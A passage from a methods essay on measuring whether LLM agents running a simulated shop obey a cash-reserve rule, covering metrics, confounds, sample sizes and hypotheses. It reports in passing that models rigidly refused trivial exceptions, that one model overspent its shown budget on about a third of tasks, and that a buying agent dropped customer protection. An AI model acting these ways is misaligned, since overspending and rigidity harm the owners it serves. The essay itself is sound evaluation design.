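### Decisions and disasters

Average profit doesn't show whether the agent followed the rule. Adherence is easy to calculate as the share of mornings on which the agent's orders leave at least the required reserve. Conflict-following is harder to calculate because a model can make different choices on the same morning.

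Suppose an agent leaves too little cash on half of all mornings, whether or not the rule is in its prompt. If the experimenter selects the mornings when it left too little without the rule and asks again with the rule, the agent will comply on about half of them. Conflict-following would appear to be 50%, although the rule had no effect. The experimenter can reveal this by also asking again without the rule and reporting both rates. Chan used a similar check when giving Han 40 fixed positions with no memory of earlier games. On a scale from 0 to 1, Han's orders differed by 0.29 between two sets of runs with the same general prompt and by 0.33 between runs with that prompt and runs with the I Ching, so the I Ching had no detectable effect on single decisions.

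Researchers should also analyse every run under its assigned condition, whatever the agent did with the rule. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, shows that analysing only the runs in which the agent mentioned the rule can make a useless rule look effective. If half of all runs succeed with or without a rule, and the agent happens to cite the rule only in successful runs, then 100% of the runs that cite it succeed, compared with 50% of the runs without the rule. In a few extra runs, researchers could ask the agent to write down its cash forecast, what the rule requires and its order, as in the poker diagnostic, to show where mistakes arise.

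To measure the worst cases, the experimenter could report the share of quarters that lose more than $10,000 and the average loss in the worst 5% of runs. Detecting a change in rare losses also takes many runs. A fall from 25% to 8% of quarters, as in Bansal and colleagues' final test, would take about 77 runs in each of the two groups to detect. In that test, quarters with a supplier shock accounted for more than 80% of the variation among quarters of the same type. Leaving out the shock quarters would reduce the sample needed to detect a $1,000 interaction to about 63 runs per cell, but would also remove most of the severe losses that a cash reserve is supposed to prevent.

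### Removing the rule or changing the business

In another test, the experimenter gives the agent the correct rule for 45 days. On the morning of day 46, they start two runs from the same saved state and delete the rule from the prompt in one. Both runs start with the same cash and stock, so any earlier benefit of the rule to the business can't explain a later difference. If the reserve soon shrinks in the run without the rule in its prompt, the agent was relying on the prompt. If it doesn't, the agent may have adopted the habit or copied the rule into its notebook. A third run, with the rule deleted from the notebook too, would help distinguish these.

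The experimenter can also keep the rule and move the agent to a business where following it does harm. For example, emergency purchases might cost little more than wholesale, so the $3,000 reserve would earn more if spent on inventory. The experimenter should use the scripted buyer to confirm that holding the reserve now lowers profit.

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) reports that Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI models almost always refused to make exceptions to a rule in hypothetical cases, even for flour that cost one cent more than a stated limit, while 303 people were more flexible. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025) includes a similar case, in which a company's purchasing agent has a strict budget of $1,500 and needs an item that costs $1,501.50. Answers to such questions may be a poor guide to behaviour during a long task. For example, GPT-4.1 mini overspent on about a third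 of the paid-tool tasks when it was shown its budget.

An agent that keeps an unsuitable reserve may be right to do so, because the owner may want strict obedience. The test should therefore use two versions of the prompt, one that forbids exceptions and one that allows them when the reserve costs more than it protects. A good agent would depart from the rule only under the second version. Even then, it might misjudge when an exception is justified, as the produce buyer did when its instructions let it drop customer protection because of cost.

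### What each hypothesis predicts

| Hypothesis | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules restrict stronger models | At equal headroom, the correct rule helps the stronger version less or lowers its profit | At equal headroom, the stronger version gains at least as much |
| Rules help where there is headroom | The gap in uplift disappears when both versions start level | A clear gap remains even when both make the same errors that the rule could correct |
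| Rules are insurance | Very large losses become rarer, at a small cost in normal quarters | Profit rises in every kind of quarter but the worst losses don't change |
| Training teaches the rule | After training, the agent keeps about $3,000 without the rule, and the rule adds less | The trained version gains more from the rule than the untrained one |

More than one of these could be true. A reserve might correct everyday overspending in a weak model and serve only as insurance for a strong one.

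Before anyone tries the rule, software can help test the headroom hypothesis by counting the errors the rule could correct, which are the mornings when an agent without the rule leaves less than $3,000.

The experimenter could use the log of rejected orders to test Khan's claim about handcuffs directly, by restoring the conditions of each morning when the software rejected an order and letting the order through. If these orders tend to make money for the stronger version and lose money for the weaker one, the rule is restraining the stronger version's good judgement and the weaker version's bad judgement.

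An interaction near zero would be harder to interpret. With 246 runs per cell, the 95% confidence interval extends about $700 either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of exactly zero would be compatible with a $600 difference. Showing that a factor changes the value of the rule by less than $500, again with 80% power, would take about 1,070 runs per cell.
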